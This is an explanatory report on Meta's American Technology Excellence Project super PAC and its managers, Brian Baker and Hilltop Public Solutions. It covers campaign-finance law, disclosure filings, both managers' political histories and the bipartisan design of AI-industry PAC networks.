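# Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions, who run Meta's state-level super PAC

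## What Meta set up and whom it put in charge

The American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP) is a political committee that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched on September 23, 2025 to help elect state officials friendly to the technology industry. It works outside California, where Meta had launched a separate committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California, a month earlier. Meta chose a Republican strategist, Brian Baker, and a Democratic consulting firm, Hilltop Public Solutions, to run ATEP. Two more committees soon joined the network, one to support Republican candidates and one to support Democrats.

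### Super PACs, federal and nonfederal

ATEP is a super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Its spending for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure. For example, a super PAC can mail every voter in a district a leaflet that praises a legislator, but it cannot ask the legislator's campaign manager which streets to send it to or pay the campaign's own printing bill.

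Two court decisions in 2010 made such committees possible. In *Citizens United* the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend independently on elections, and in *SpeechNow* a federal appeals court allowed groups that only spend independently to take contributions of any size. Several states have since tried to cap contributions to super PACs and lost in court. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit in 2024, a federal judge blocked it in July 2025, and the appeal was still pending in January 2026. Critics say the ban on coordination with campaigns is weak, partly because a campaign can publicly announce what it wants outside groups to do.

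A company has few other ways to put large sums into elections. As Meta notes on its political engagement page, federal law bars corporations from giving to federal candidates, so in 2011 the company formed an ordinary PAC for employees who wanted to support them. Meta also gives corporate money directly to state candidates where the law allows. Many states cap these gifts, but the caps don't apply to independent spending.

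ATEP is also a nonfederal committee, which means it works in state and local elections and does not report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees money in races for Congress and the presidency. It is organized under Section 527 of the tax code, which covers groups whose main purpose is to influence elections. These groups report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), state regulators, or both.

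According to the IRS's *Political organization filing and disclosure* page, a group registers on Form 8871 and reports its contributions and spending on Form 8872. The reports must name anyone who gave $200 or more in a year and list payments of $500 or more to any person, according to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*. The law requires the reports to be published in a searchable online database within 48 hours. A group that fails to disclose owes a penalty proportional to the amount involved, though the IRS may waive it for reasonable cause.

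So a nonfederal committee discloses a good deal, and more than a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may do some election work and usually need not name its donors. The trouble is that the information arrives late and in pieces. Groups that report to the IRS can file as seldom as twice a year when no general election is due. ProPublica's *California* page, part of the newsroom's database of Section 527 groups, lists a $45 million contribution to ATEP on September 24, 2025, the day after the launch. The sum appears in the committee's year-end report, a type of filing that can come as late as January 31. News of the full amount followed that calendar: on February 2, AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) carried a report that Meta had put $65 million into ATEP and the California committee together. (Meta later took back $25 million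 of it, as Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reported in October.)

The IRS database also has gaps by design, because a group that works only on state or local offices and regularly files public reports with a state need not send the IRS itemized ones. Of 7,997 organizations in California that have registered under Section 527, ProPublica finds only 398 with itemized electronic reports. Some of the others file elsewhere, and some have nothing to report. The system may also have faults. In April 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, asked the IRS for internal records about errors, glitches and rejected filings involving Form 8872. Totals from this database are the best available national figures for Meta's committees, but they need checking against state filings.

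Totals for AI money in the 2026 elections depend on which records are counted. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used FEC records and found that two AI super PAC networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries. A count like that excludes committees that spend only on state races. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) used FEC filings to count more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs for at least seven congressional candidates. Meta spent more than $1.2 million for Republicans in state races that season, but this spending appears in a different set of reports, which Texas Scorecard examined.

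### The launch announcement

Meta gave the announcement first to Axios, which published it as *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland put the investment in the "tens of millions" of dollars. She could not yet say which states would come first, and said Meta had not decided how many people the PAC would employ.

Holland gave the effort three aims: to promote and defend American technology companies and leadership, to advocate for progress in AI, and to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The third aim matches Meta's existing lobbying for laws that would make app stores verify users' ages and obtain a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Such laws would put much of the work on the companies that run the stores.

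Holland justified the PAC by saying that legislators had introduced about 1,100 state technology proposals that year, that Meta considered such proposals poorly crafted, and that they could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. The 1,100 figure covers technology policy in general and counts introduced bills, many of which never become law. Quartz, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 38 states had adopted new AI laws in 2025 by the time of the launch. Axios' account includes no estimate of the harm to the United States and no example of a bill that would cause it.

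Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, also complained about a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". *Patchwork* is the industry's word for AI laws that differ from state to state, so that a company with users everywhere has to meet many sets of rules. This complaint is separate from the one about China. A single strict national law would end the patchwork but still leave Meta with rules it considers burdensome. Electing sympathetic state legislators might get the company lighter rules, but it would not by itself make fifty legislatures agree.

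### Why statehouses mattered

Congress passed little technology law in 2025. It enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, against intimate deepfakes, but no general framework for AI. House Republicans had also put a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the industry wanted, into that summer's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. As PYMNTS explains in *Meta Launches New Super PAC to Push Back On State AI Regulations* (2025), that left the states free to write their own rules.

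Some states were moving to regulate AI when Meta made its announcement. California's legislature had just approved Senate Bill 53, which requires certain AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Built In's *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* noted that the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it within days. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Its legislators met in a special session in August 2025 to revise the law before it took effect, but the talks collapsed.

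Axios offered a reason for spending on state elections as well as lobbying. Congress struggles to pass anything, which helps lobbyists who want to stop a bill. State legislatures pass bills much more easily, so lobbyists there have to win more fights on the merits, and it matters more who holds the seats. This is a political reporter's judgment, but it fits the record well, since 38 states have new AI laws and Congress has no framework. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also announced $100 million for a super PAC of their own, Leading the Future.

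Federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones, remained unsettled in late 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to tie some federal funding to states' compliance. The White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law in March 2026, but Congress had not enacted a general override by the autumn, and states were still legislating. In July 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described blocking state AI rules as a purpose of the industry's election spending.

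### What it means to run the PAC

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired Baker, a longtime Republican operative, before the 2024 election to strengthen ties with Republican officials, according to a New York Times report that Quartz cites. Nonprofits have paid Hilltop, which is based in Washington, DC, for work including campaign management, digital advertising and government relations, according to the tax returns used for Siviq's *Hilltop Public Solutions* page.

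News reports agreed that Baker and Hilltop would run ATEP but ranked them differently. Axios named them side by side. Quartz wrote that Baker would lead the PAC and that Hilltop would "also manage" it, while Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation* said Baker would run it "with an assist from" Hilltop. Engadget was retelling the Axios story, so its phrase is poor evidence that Hilltop is the junior partner.

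The people who run a super PAC choose which races to spend on, which means finding out which seats are open, which incumbents are in danger and where the candidates stand on the sponsor's issues. Polls help them judge whether a favored candidate can win and which messages move voters. The committee usually hires outside vendors to make advertisements, buy airtime, send mailings and contact voters. A treasurer keeps the accounts and files the reports. Everyone involved also has to stay clear of the campaigns' private plans, which takes particular care at a consulting firm that also works for candidates.

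The launch coverage shows Baker doing only one part of this work, speaking for the PAC. "We'll fight to keep the US ahead of the curve," he said in the statement that Quartz printed. Neither Axios nor Quartz quoted anyone from Hilltop or reported who would choose the races, order the polls or approve the advertisements. According to Meta's own page, its Head of Global Policy oversees all the company's political activity, including contributions, so a Meta executive is responsible for the decision to fund ATEP. The page does not explain whether the company also approves individual candidates or leaves that to Baker and Hilltop.

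Later filings give more detail, but about the two party committees rather than ATEP itself. Texas Scorecard found that the Republican committee, Forge the Future Project, paid for advertising, mail and voter outreach. Its treasurer is Khaki Brownlow, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* page. The Democratic committee, Making Our Tomorrow, has Nhi Pham as treasurer, according to ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow* page and the committee's Illinois registration.

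The Illinois record shows most clearly who holds a formal position. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* page lists the committee's chair as a Brian Rice of Washington, DC, the same name as the Meta vice president who announced ATEP. Meta is the only donor, with $750,000. Between February 18 and March 9, 2026, the committee made 39 payments totaling $561,032, all to one vendor, Progressive Campaign Solutions LLC. Neither Baker nor Hilltop is listed as an officer or payee.

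Baker and Hilltop may still have shaped that spending. Campaign finance reports record officers, donors and payments, but not who decided which candidates to help. A strategist could draw up the list of races, hand it to a vendor and appear in the committee's reports only as the recipient of a fee. If Meta paid the fee from its own accounts, the reports might not show even that. It is also possible that their job never included that spending. Meta named Baker and Hilltop as managers of ATEP in September 2025, and the party committees' first reports to the IRS begin only in mid-November. An earlier version of Meta's political engagement page listed just two Section 527 groups, ATEP and the California committee. The current version lists four and does not identify the managers of any of them.

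## The earlier political work of Baker and Hilltop

For most of the 2010s, Baker ran political groups for one wealthy Republican family, while Hilltop worked on Democratic campaigns and on state campaigns for large companies.

### Baker and the Ricketts family

Baker advised Republican senators Bob Dole of Kansas and Richard Shelby of Alabama before working for Joe Ricketts, the founder of the brokerage firm TD Ameritrade. In 2010 Ricketts set up two groups to campaign against federal spending, a super PAC called the Ending Spending Action Fund and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Ending Spending, Inc. A January 2013 profile by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, lists Baker as president of the super PAC and as chairman and general counsel of the nonprofit.

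Ricketts, the fund's founder, supplied about $12.2 million of the $14 million it raised for the 2012 elections, according to FactCheck.org's *Ending Spending Action Fund*. The casino owner Sheldon Adelson and his wife, Miriam, gave $575,000 each.

Ballotpedia's *ESAFund*, an entry under the fund's later name, lists the 2012 spending candidate by candidate. Grouped by race, it comes to $13,250,766:

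| Race in 2012 | For the Republican | Against opponents | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | $4,737,866 (Mitt Romney) | $5,172,804 (Barack Obama) | Obama |
| Senate, Nebraska | $856,735 (Deb Fischer) | $653,776 (Bob Kerrey, Democrat); $124,181 (Jon Bruning, Republican) | Fischer |
| Senate, Ohio | $416,289 (Josh Mandel) | $402,680 (Sherrod Brown) | Brown |
| Senate, Arizona | $275,572 (Jeff Flake) | $310,250 (Richard Carmona) | Flake |
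| Senate, Texas | $162,156 (Ted Cruz) | none | Cruz |
| Senate, Virginia | $735 (George Allen) | $134,950 (Tim Kaine) | Kaine |
| Four other Senate races | $2,772 | none | One Republican, three Democrats |

Ballotpedia also cites an analysis that found 15.3 percent of this money got the desired result. Three quarters of the money went into the presidential race, so any group that spent as large a share on Romney would have scored badly. The Republican primary in Nebraska is a better test of skill. Fischer was not the favorite when the fund bought $255,000 of late ads for her and against her opponents, and the Center for Public Integrity credits those ads with helping her win the nomination. A modest sum can matter in a primary that few people follow, and most state legislative races get even less attention.

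Baker's groups did little in state elections. When Governor Scott Walker of Wisconsin faced a recall vote in 2012, the fund used a separate state committee, Ending Spending Action Fund Wisconsin, to spend $245,000 on an ad supporting him. Wisconsin did not require such committees to name their donors, so the ad's donors are unknown. Ballotpedia lists the fund among 29 conservative groups scrutinized in a later investigation related to Walker, which ended in 2015. In 2013 the fund also spent $200,000 against Terry McAuliffe, the Democrat who won the Virginia governor's race. These are small amounts for a super PAC that spent almost $24 million in 2014.

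The fund drew the most attention for an advertising campaign that it never ran. In May 2012 *The New York Times* obtained a $10 million proposal, which became known as the "Ricketts Plan", for ads about Obama's former pastor, the Reverend Jeremiah Wright, and Wright's rhetoric on race. Baker said in a statement for Ricketts the same day that outside vendors had submitted the plan, that it was one of several, and that Ricketts was "neither the author nor the funder". He added that Ricketts rejected "attacks that seek to divide us socially or culturally" and would keep to fiscal policy. Romney denounced the plan too. Baker was speaking for Ricketts, but the Center for Public Integrity also reports that Ricketts turned the proposal down. Even so, the vendors' pitch had become a national story with Ricketts's name on it. Such publicity is a greater risk for a donor such as Meta, which has a consumer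 brand to protect.

### "Regardless of party affiliation"

Both Ricketts groups called themselves nonpartisan. The fund said it supported candidates "regardless of party affiliation" if they favored free enterprise, smaller government and a balanced budget. Ricketts had registered as an independent.

In 2012 the fund spent $6.67 million opposing Democrats, $6.45 million supporting Republicans, and nothing supporting Democrats. The only Republican it opposed was Bruning, who was running against Fischer in the primary. In 2014 Peter Overby of NPR wrote in Connecticut Public's *A Political Family, Funding And Running On Both Sides Of The Aisle* that Ending Spending "has always backed Republicans".

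The groups' label could still have been sincere. Few Democrats in those years ran on shrinking the government, so a donor could apply a fiscal test honestly and end up with one party's candidates. Baker's own explanations make this harder to believe. In 2014 the fund spent about $750,000 in a Republican primary in North Carolina, trying to unseat Representative Walter Jones. Baker called this "an easy and obvious choice", because Jones had voted with President Obama more than any other House Republican had. That is a test of party loyalty, not of fiscal policy. (Jones won anyway.)

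Baker's pay from Ending Spending rose from $430,886 in 2016 to $2.895 million in 2017, according to *Dark money group Ending Spending spent nearly $3 million in 2017* by CREW, a watchdog group that obtained the nonprofit's tax return. He earned more from the nonprofit that year than in the previous seven combined, and his pay made up 53 percent of its spending. Meanwhile, its income had dropped from $11.1 million to $1 million. The increase was in base salary, and Joe Ricketts, by then the only listed board member, appears to have approved it. CREW looked for activity that might explain the raise and found little beyond $1.3 million of spending on a special election in Georgia.

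### From opposing Trump to supporting him

The Ricketts family opposed Donald Trump in early 2016. Their first choice for president, Scott Walker, had already dropped out. In January Marlene Ricketts, Joe's wife, gave $3 million to a new super PAC that a Republican strategist had formed to stop Trump, and this was nearly all the money it had at the end of the month, according to FactCheck.org's *Our Principles PAC*. Trump noticed, and in February he warned on Twitter that the family "better be careful". CNN (2016) reported from federal records that Joe and Marlene had given at least $5.5 million by May.

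Baker's documented part in the story begins with the reversal in September 2016, when, as Joe Ricketts's political strategist, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that Ricketts would give at least $1 million to help Trump. According to CBS News' *Ricketts Family Pledge $1 Million To Donald Trump*, he said that the family could not sit back and watch Hillary Clinton win and that it was "time to unite behind the nominees", but he did not claim that they had come to admire Trump.

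The groups were a super PAC, Future45, and its companion nonprofit, 45Committee. Republican donors had started both in 2015 to attack Clinton, and both had gone quiet. Joe's son Todd Ricketts took them over in September 2016, according to FactCheck.org's *Future45/45Committee* (2016), and Baker was president of each. By MapLight's count, the Adelsons gave $20 million of the $25 million that Future45 received that year.

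Between October 4 and November 5, 2016, 45Committee spent $21.3 million supporting Trump or opposing Clinton, and Future45 spent $20.7 million opposing Clinton, according to the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* on a later complaint. Fortune (2016) described the two groups as the top big-money helper to Trump and quoted Baker promoting their closing ad, which was about the FBI's renewed interest in Clinton's emails.

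45Committee, unlike Future45, did not have to name its donors. Todd Ricketts reportedly used this as a selling point with donors who wanted to help Trump without being seen doing it. Issue One's *The 45Committee* found that four unidentified donors had each given the nonprofit $7.5 million, together at least 60 percent of what it raised in its first two years.

In the complaint, filed in 2018, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that 45Committee was a political committee and should have registered and reported as one. One test is whether a group's major purpose is to elect a federal candidate. By the complaint's figures, election ads made up 51.7 percent of 45Committee's spending in calendar year 2016. The group counted by its fiscal year instead, which lowered the share to 49 percent, and said that it mainly did issue advocacy. The commission's lawyers agreed with the complaint and advised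 the commissioners to find reason to believe that 45Committee had broken the law, but this advice was not a ruling.

Baker kept supporting Trump after the election. 45Committee claimed to have spent more than $4 million on ads for Trump's cabinet nominees, and during the 2018 midterms Baker was still president of Future45, which said it stood with "The Trump/Pence Administration", as Sludge's *2018 Midterms* (2018) reported.

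### Baker's work for Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg's trouble with Republicans came largely from the 2020 election, when he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $400 million to help run polling places during the pandemic. They saw the gift as nonpartisan. Republicans called the money "Zuckerbucks" and accused him of trying to raise turnout in Democratic areas.

After that criticism, Zuckerberg hired Baker to improve his standing with Republican officials and right-wing media, according to a September 2024 *New York Times* article reprinted in the NZ Herald. The article gives no date for the hire. Before the 2024 election, Baker's message to Trump and his top aides was that Zuckerberg did not plan to make such donations again.

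Baker kept his access after Trump won. In November 2024, he and two senior Meta policy executives, Joel Kaplan and Kevin Martin, met Susie Wiles, the incoming White House chief of staff, at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. Zuckerberg dined with Trump there during the same visit. BizPac Review (2024), a conservative site, quotes this account from *The Wall Street Journal*, which relied on unnamed sources. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg co-hosted an inauguration reception in January 2025 with Todd Ricketts, Miriam Adelson and others. Baker had worked with money from both families, but that is not evidence that he arranged the event.

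Some coverage of ATEP's launch described Baker as a Trump adviser. MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation* uses the phrase "Trump advisor", but the Axios story it is based on calls him only a "longtime Republican operative". The *Times* and the *Journal* both call him a Republican strategist, which is the safer description. His known dealings with Trump's circle were on behalf of other people, first the Ricketts family and then Zuckerberg. In 2016 he was also running a super PAC that the law barred from coordinating with Trump's campaign, so a formal advisory post would have been legally risky.

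### Hilltop's founder and clients

Nick Baldick, Hilltop's founder and managing partner, previously worked in Democratic presidential politics. He worked on Bill Clinton's 1992 primary campaign and later in the Clinton White House's political office. He ran Al Gore's New Hampshire primary campaign in 2000, and in 2003 he managed John Edwards's presidential campaign, which had 150 employees and a budget of roughly $33 million. These details come from a biography on LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. The biography reads like the firm's own publicity, so its claims of success deserve less trust than its list of jobs.

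Baldick and Mo Elleithee started Hilltop in January 2006, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative group's website, which cites Politico for the date. Elleithee left in 2013 to become communications director of the Democratic National Committee. By 2018 the firm had listed offices or staff in eleven places besides Washington, including Alaska, Colorado, Missouri, Montana and Nevada.

Hilltop's campaign clients were Democrats. InfluenceWatch, using federal records up to June 2018, counted more than $2 million in payments from 39 Democratic or left-of-center campaigns and committees, including the presidential campaigns of Obama and Hillary Clinton. Hilltop also worked for the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the National Education Association, the League of Conservation Voters and Tom Steyer's NextGen Climate Action.

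Later tax returns show much the same mix. The largest payment Siviq lists is $2.1 million in 2015 from the New Venture Fund, a nonprofit that manages projects for mostly progressive donors. The Western Conservation Foundation paid $468,450 over two years, and For Our Future Action Fund, a progressive group, paid $373,500. Two smaller clients were closer to the technology business. United for Patent Reform paid $132,000 for campaign management in 2022, and the Digital Progress Institute paid $119,550 for digital advertising in 2024.

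Baldick's biography also advertises "dozens" of grassroots, state and local campaigns for Fortune 100 companies. It describes three unnamed clients: a major airline, the largest US financial services company and the world's largest private healthcare provider. So Hilltop had run state-level campaigns for big companies well before it worked for Meta.

Besides Baldick, the partner with the best-documented recent record is Courtni Pugh, who works in California. APAICS's *Courtni Pugh*, a profile from around the end of 2024, says she was senior adviser for California to Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign and general consultant to that year's successful ballot measure on the freedom to marry. She held several senior posts at SEIU. Around 2010 she led a $5 million independent expenditure campaign, much of it in Spanish, for Jerry Brown's run for governor. ATEP exists to do the same type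 of spending. Other well-known figures, such as former Senator Mark Begich of Alaska and the Colorado strategist Craig Hughes, joined Hilltop between 2013 and 2015, and it is unclear whether they are still there.

### Two cases where corporate and Democratic work met

Hilltop's website claimed that the firm had managed a coalition campaign of nearly $100 million in support of the health law that Congress passed in 2010. Two of the groups that advertised for the law, Healthy Economy Now and Americans for Stable Quality Care, got money from PhRMA, the drug industry's lobbying group, and had the Obama White House's support. Hilltop was "directly involved in the establishment" of both, according to a 2012 memo, quoted by InfluenceWatch, from the Republican majority staff of a House committee. The staff opposed the law and had good reason to make the arrangement look bad.

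The arrangement suited both sides. The White House wanted television ads and one fewer powerful opponent. The drug companies had agreed in 2009 to give up about $80 billion in revenue over ten years, and in return they expected to avoid measures they feared more, such as government negotiation of Medicare drug prices. The law would also bring them millions of newly insured customers. Hilltop's party and its client wanted the same bill during that campaign, so the firm did not have to choose between them.

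In New York City, Baldick and another Hilltop partner, Bill Hyers, advised Bill de Blasio's winning campaign for mayor in 2013. Over the next 18 months, the firm received about $330,000 from the campaign and from the Campaign for One New York, a nonprofit that promoted the mayor's agenda. During that period it also advised City Hall on communications while it had clients with business before the city, including Airbnb and Fortis Property Group, which was redeveloping a hospital site in Brooklyn. InfluenceWatch takes this account from a 2015 article in *The New York Times*.

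Common Cause New York, a watchdog group, raised concerns, and Hilltop replied that it did not lobby City Hall. In 2017 the *New York Post* reported, citing emails, that the firm's employees had tried to set up a meeting between city officials and a client, Spruce Technology, which later won more than $6 million in city contracts. This does not prove that the meeting request led to the contracts, or that Hilltop's reply was false, since lobbying laws define the term narrowly and may not cover asking for a meeting. But the critics were worried about more than lobbying in the legal sense, because a firm that helps a mayor get elected and then advises him can be useful to a company without lobbying anyone.

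Hilltop also registered to lobby in Rhode Island in 2018, representing the contact lens seller 1-800-Contacts against two state bills. The job was small, but Meta wants similar help with bills it dislikes in state legislatures.

### What each brings to Meta's project

Baker knows how to run a super PAC funded mostly by one donor, and how to speak for that donor when something goes wrong. He has picked sides in Republican primaries and has Zuckerberg's trust. He is weaker at the state level, where his earlier groups spent little. Hilltop has a stronger state record and knows the unions and other allies that Democratic legislators listen to. Many of those allies want stricter rules for AI than Meta does, which could make Hilltop valuable to Meta or strain Hilltop's ties with its other clients.

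Neither Siviq nor InfluenceWatch lists Facebook or Meta as an earlier client of Hilltop, but this is only weak evidence that the firm never worked for the company. Nonprofits name only their highest-paid contractors in their tax returns, and companies do not file such returns. Federal election records cover payments from campaigns and committees, so a consulting contract with Facebook would not appear there either.

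A list of clients also leaves out who at the firm did the work and what advice they gave. Without dates, it can hide which clients overlapped. De Blasio and Airbnb are both unremarkable names on Hilltop's list, but the objection in New York was that the firm worked for both at the same time.

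## How the PAC says it will back both parties, and why

When ATEP launched, Axios reported that it would work to elect state candidates from both parties, while Quartz wrote that it would endorse politicians regardless of party. Axios's version requires Meta to help some Republicans and some Democrats, though not equally. Quartz's version only requires Meta to ignore party labels, and it could do that and still end up with one party's candidates, as the Ricketts family's fund did in 2012.

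### Who qualifies for support

Rice gave the fullest description of the candidates Meta wanted, saying they would "embrace AI development, champion the U.S. technology industry" and defend American technology leadership at home and abroad. Baker asked for legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries". These phrases restate two of ATEP's three priorities, American technology leadership and progress in AI. The third is parental control over children's use of apps and AI.

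Hardly any candidate would fail the first two tests. Candidates for state legislatures don't campaign on ceding the future to China, and a legislator who voted for California's Senate Bill 53 could argue that safer AI is good for American companies. The statements mention no bill, vote or questionnaire that a voter could use to judge whether Meta agrees. Fifty legislatures consider different bills every year, so a national list would soon be out of date, but ATEP could still give its reasons for each race.

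ATEP's parental priority, as worded, covers two kinds of law that would put parents in charge. Meta has lobbied for one kind, which would require app stores to check ages and get parental approval. The other would require Instagram itself to get the parent's approval, so Meta would have to do the work. A voter can check the priority only by reading it alongside Meta's lobbying and looking up whether a candidate supported an app-store bill.

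The list of three priorities does not mention data centers. Meta owns AI data center campuses in Texas, where officials have clashed over whether to regulate such projects because of the state's water crisis. The Texas Tribune expects the issue to be prominent when the legislature meets in 2027. According to Anastasakos, Meta's PACs were most active in states that were considering AI bills or moratoriums on data centers. Meta's political engagement page does mention policies that help it build physical infrastructure, but it lists them under economic growth. A candidate's position on a local water dispute might matter to the PAC, but voters could not tell that from the three priorities alone.

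The registration papers are even vaguer. The two party committees told the IRS, in identical words, that their purpose is to "support or oppose the election of state and local candidates," according to ProPublica. That wording mentions neither AI nor a party, would suit almost any state political group, and leaves room for attack ads. Meta has pledged to stay positive, according to the Illinois political columnist Rich Miller, but the registration does not bind it to that. The launch reports in Axios and Quartz do not quote the purpose that ATEP gave the IRS.

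### How the money moved

Meta put its $45 million into ATEP at the start, but the two party committees received nothing until the first quarter of 2026, when Meta's network gave each $2.75 million. Forge the Future Project, the Republican arm, had spent $1.36 million of that by March 31. Making Our Tomorrow, the Democratic arm, had spent about half as much, $694,332, according to ProPublica.

The best-documented payment is the $750,000 that Making Our Tomorrow reported in Illinois, which came directly from Meta on February 12, according to Follow the Money IL. Some or all of the remaining $4.75 million may have passed through ATEP, but the quarterly totals don't show whether it did. For now, it is safer to describe Meta as the common source of money for all three committees than to treat the party arms as branches funded by ATEP.

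The party arms' combined $5.5 million is only 12 percent of what Meta gave ATEP. ATEP returned much of the rest to Meta in two refunds in July and August 2026, together worth $22 million, and the California committee returned another $3 million. Anastasakos takes these figures from *The New York Times*. A Meta spokesperson told the newspaper that the refunds were part of "adjustments" but did not explain them. Meta could therefore announce a very large fund for state elections and later take back nearly half of ATEP's share.

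### Who leads each arm

The public records name neither Baker nor Hilltop, though their backgrounds suggest that Baker would lead the Republican arm and Hilltop the Democratic one. The chair listed in the Illinois filing shares Rice's name, so on paper the Democratic arm looks more like a committee run by Meta than by a Democratic consulting firm.

### Why Meta would want both parties

Meta cites the patchwork of state laws and the AI race with China as reasons for spending on state elections. Neither explains why it wanted candidates from both parties, or why it hired one operative from each.

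Meta's political engagement page comes closest to explaining why the PAC would back both parties. It lists "political balance" among the factors Meta's federal PAC considers, but does not apply that factor to the state committees, so everything that follows about motive is inference.

The simplest reason is that different parties govern different states. Republicans control the Texas legislature and Democrats control the one in Illinois, so a company that wants friendly laws in both places needs friends in both parties. Meta's early spending followed this map. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported that the first money in Texas would go to Republicans, while the Illinois money was for at least four legislative races. The quarterly totals show how closely each arm kept to its state:

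| | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Party in control of the legislature | Republican | Democratic |
| Meta's committee | Forge the Future Project | Making Our Tomorrow |
| Spending on state primaries | More than $1.2 million | $561,032 |
| Share of the committee's first-quarter spending | About 90 percent | About 80 percent |

Meta spent money in both states before the primaries. Many legislative districts are so safe for one party that its primary decides who takes the seat, and a general election campaign there would be wasted. In these primaries Meta was helping candidates against others from their own party, so it could back both parties without having to choose between them.

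Primaries are also cheap. Miller (2026), in *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races*, counted $5.5 million of independent spending on Illinois state primaries by mid-March, including the race for comptroller. Two years earlier, the total for legislative primaries was a little over $500,000. Meta's committee spent $230,000 supporting a single House candidate, so it could dominate a race with an amount that would be very small in a US Senate race.

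Partisan voters are also more likely to trust a message that seems to come from their own side, which may explain why Meta set up separate committees. In Illinois, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, sent Democratic voters mail attacking a progressive candidate for Congress, Robert Peters, for taking "corporate money", Semafor reported. The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism. Wait, What?* describes a wider pattern of companies addressing Democrats in populist language. These ads were not Meta's, but they suggest why a company would want a Democratic firm to write for Democrats, and why it might keep that work separate from its help for Republicans.

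Meta's reputation may be another reason. In a Democratic primary for the Illinois House, Demi Palecek's campaign attacked an opponent, Adam Braun, because Making Our Tomorrow was supporting him. The campaign called Zuckerberg a "MAGA billionaire", according to The Chicagoland Journal. A Democrat would find it even harder to explain help from a committee that was also advertising for Texas Republicans.

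The last likely reason is access to officeholders. Political scientists distinguish between donors who want to change who holds office and donors who want a hearing from whoever holds it. The first mostly give to one party and concentrate on close races, while the second give to incumbents of both parties, especially those on committees that handle their business.

In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get a better hearing. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had donated to campaigns, but it told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. The experiment involved individual donors and members of Congress, so it can only suggest what a company gets from a state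 legislator.

Meta's federal PAC gives like a donor seeking access, in small amounts to many members of both parties. From 2021 to 2026 it gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress, 46 percent of it to Democrats and 52 percent to Republicans, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. These figures leave out members who have since lost or retired. A typical recipient got between $2,000 and $7,000 over the whole period.

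Meta's state committees behave differently. In Illinois, about 70 percent of the spending went to two candidates who were not yet in the legislature, which looks more like an attempt to choose legislators than to be heard by them. The motives overlap, since a new member whom Meta helped elect will probably take its calls. Sitting legislators in both parties may also become more careful, because a committee that can spend in either party's primary can worry them even if it never runs a negative ad. Miller wrote that sitting legislators "generally loathe" facing primary opponents, and wondered whether companies such as Meta would one day turn on them.

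The geography and the primaries best explain why Meta would support both parties, but they only indirectly explain the choice of Baker and Hilltop. American political consultants usually work for one party, as Baker and Hilltop did, so a company that wanted experienced help on each side would normally have to hire separate consultants.

### The same design in other networks

Fairshake used this arrangement before Meta did, in the 2024 elections, with an arm for each party under a central super PAC. Sledge describes its method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and rewarding allies or possible allies in both parties. In Illinois in 2026, Fairshake spent more than $3 million against Peters and another Democrat, both of whom had voted for state regulation of cryptocurrency. But The New Republic found that crypto interests lost two of the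 four Illinois races in which they spent millions.

The two large AI networks that work mainly in federal elections copied the design:

| Network | Money comes from | Republican arm | Democratic arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's state committees | Meta | Forge the Future Project | Making Our Tomorrow |
| Fairshake | Cryptocurrency companies and investors | Defend American Jobs | Protect Progress |
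| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, Greg Brockman and others | American Mission | Think Big |
| Public First | Donors including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Defending Our Values | Jobs and Democracy PAC |

Leading the Future promised at its launch to back both Democrats and Republicans, as Fortune (2025) reported. Like Meta, it funded its arms equally, giving each $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), though another $3 million went to a state committee, American Mission Florida.

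Despite equal funding, the network's spending differed by party. When the network had spent $24.7 million, Citation Needed, a site that tracks this money, counted $9.3 million in support of Republicans, $7.2 million in support of Democrats, $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans. These totals can't show whether the network favors one side because they don't separate primaries from general elections. For example, the network spent heavily against Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York, and money spent against one Democrat in a primary helps another Democrat.

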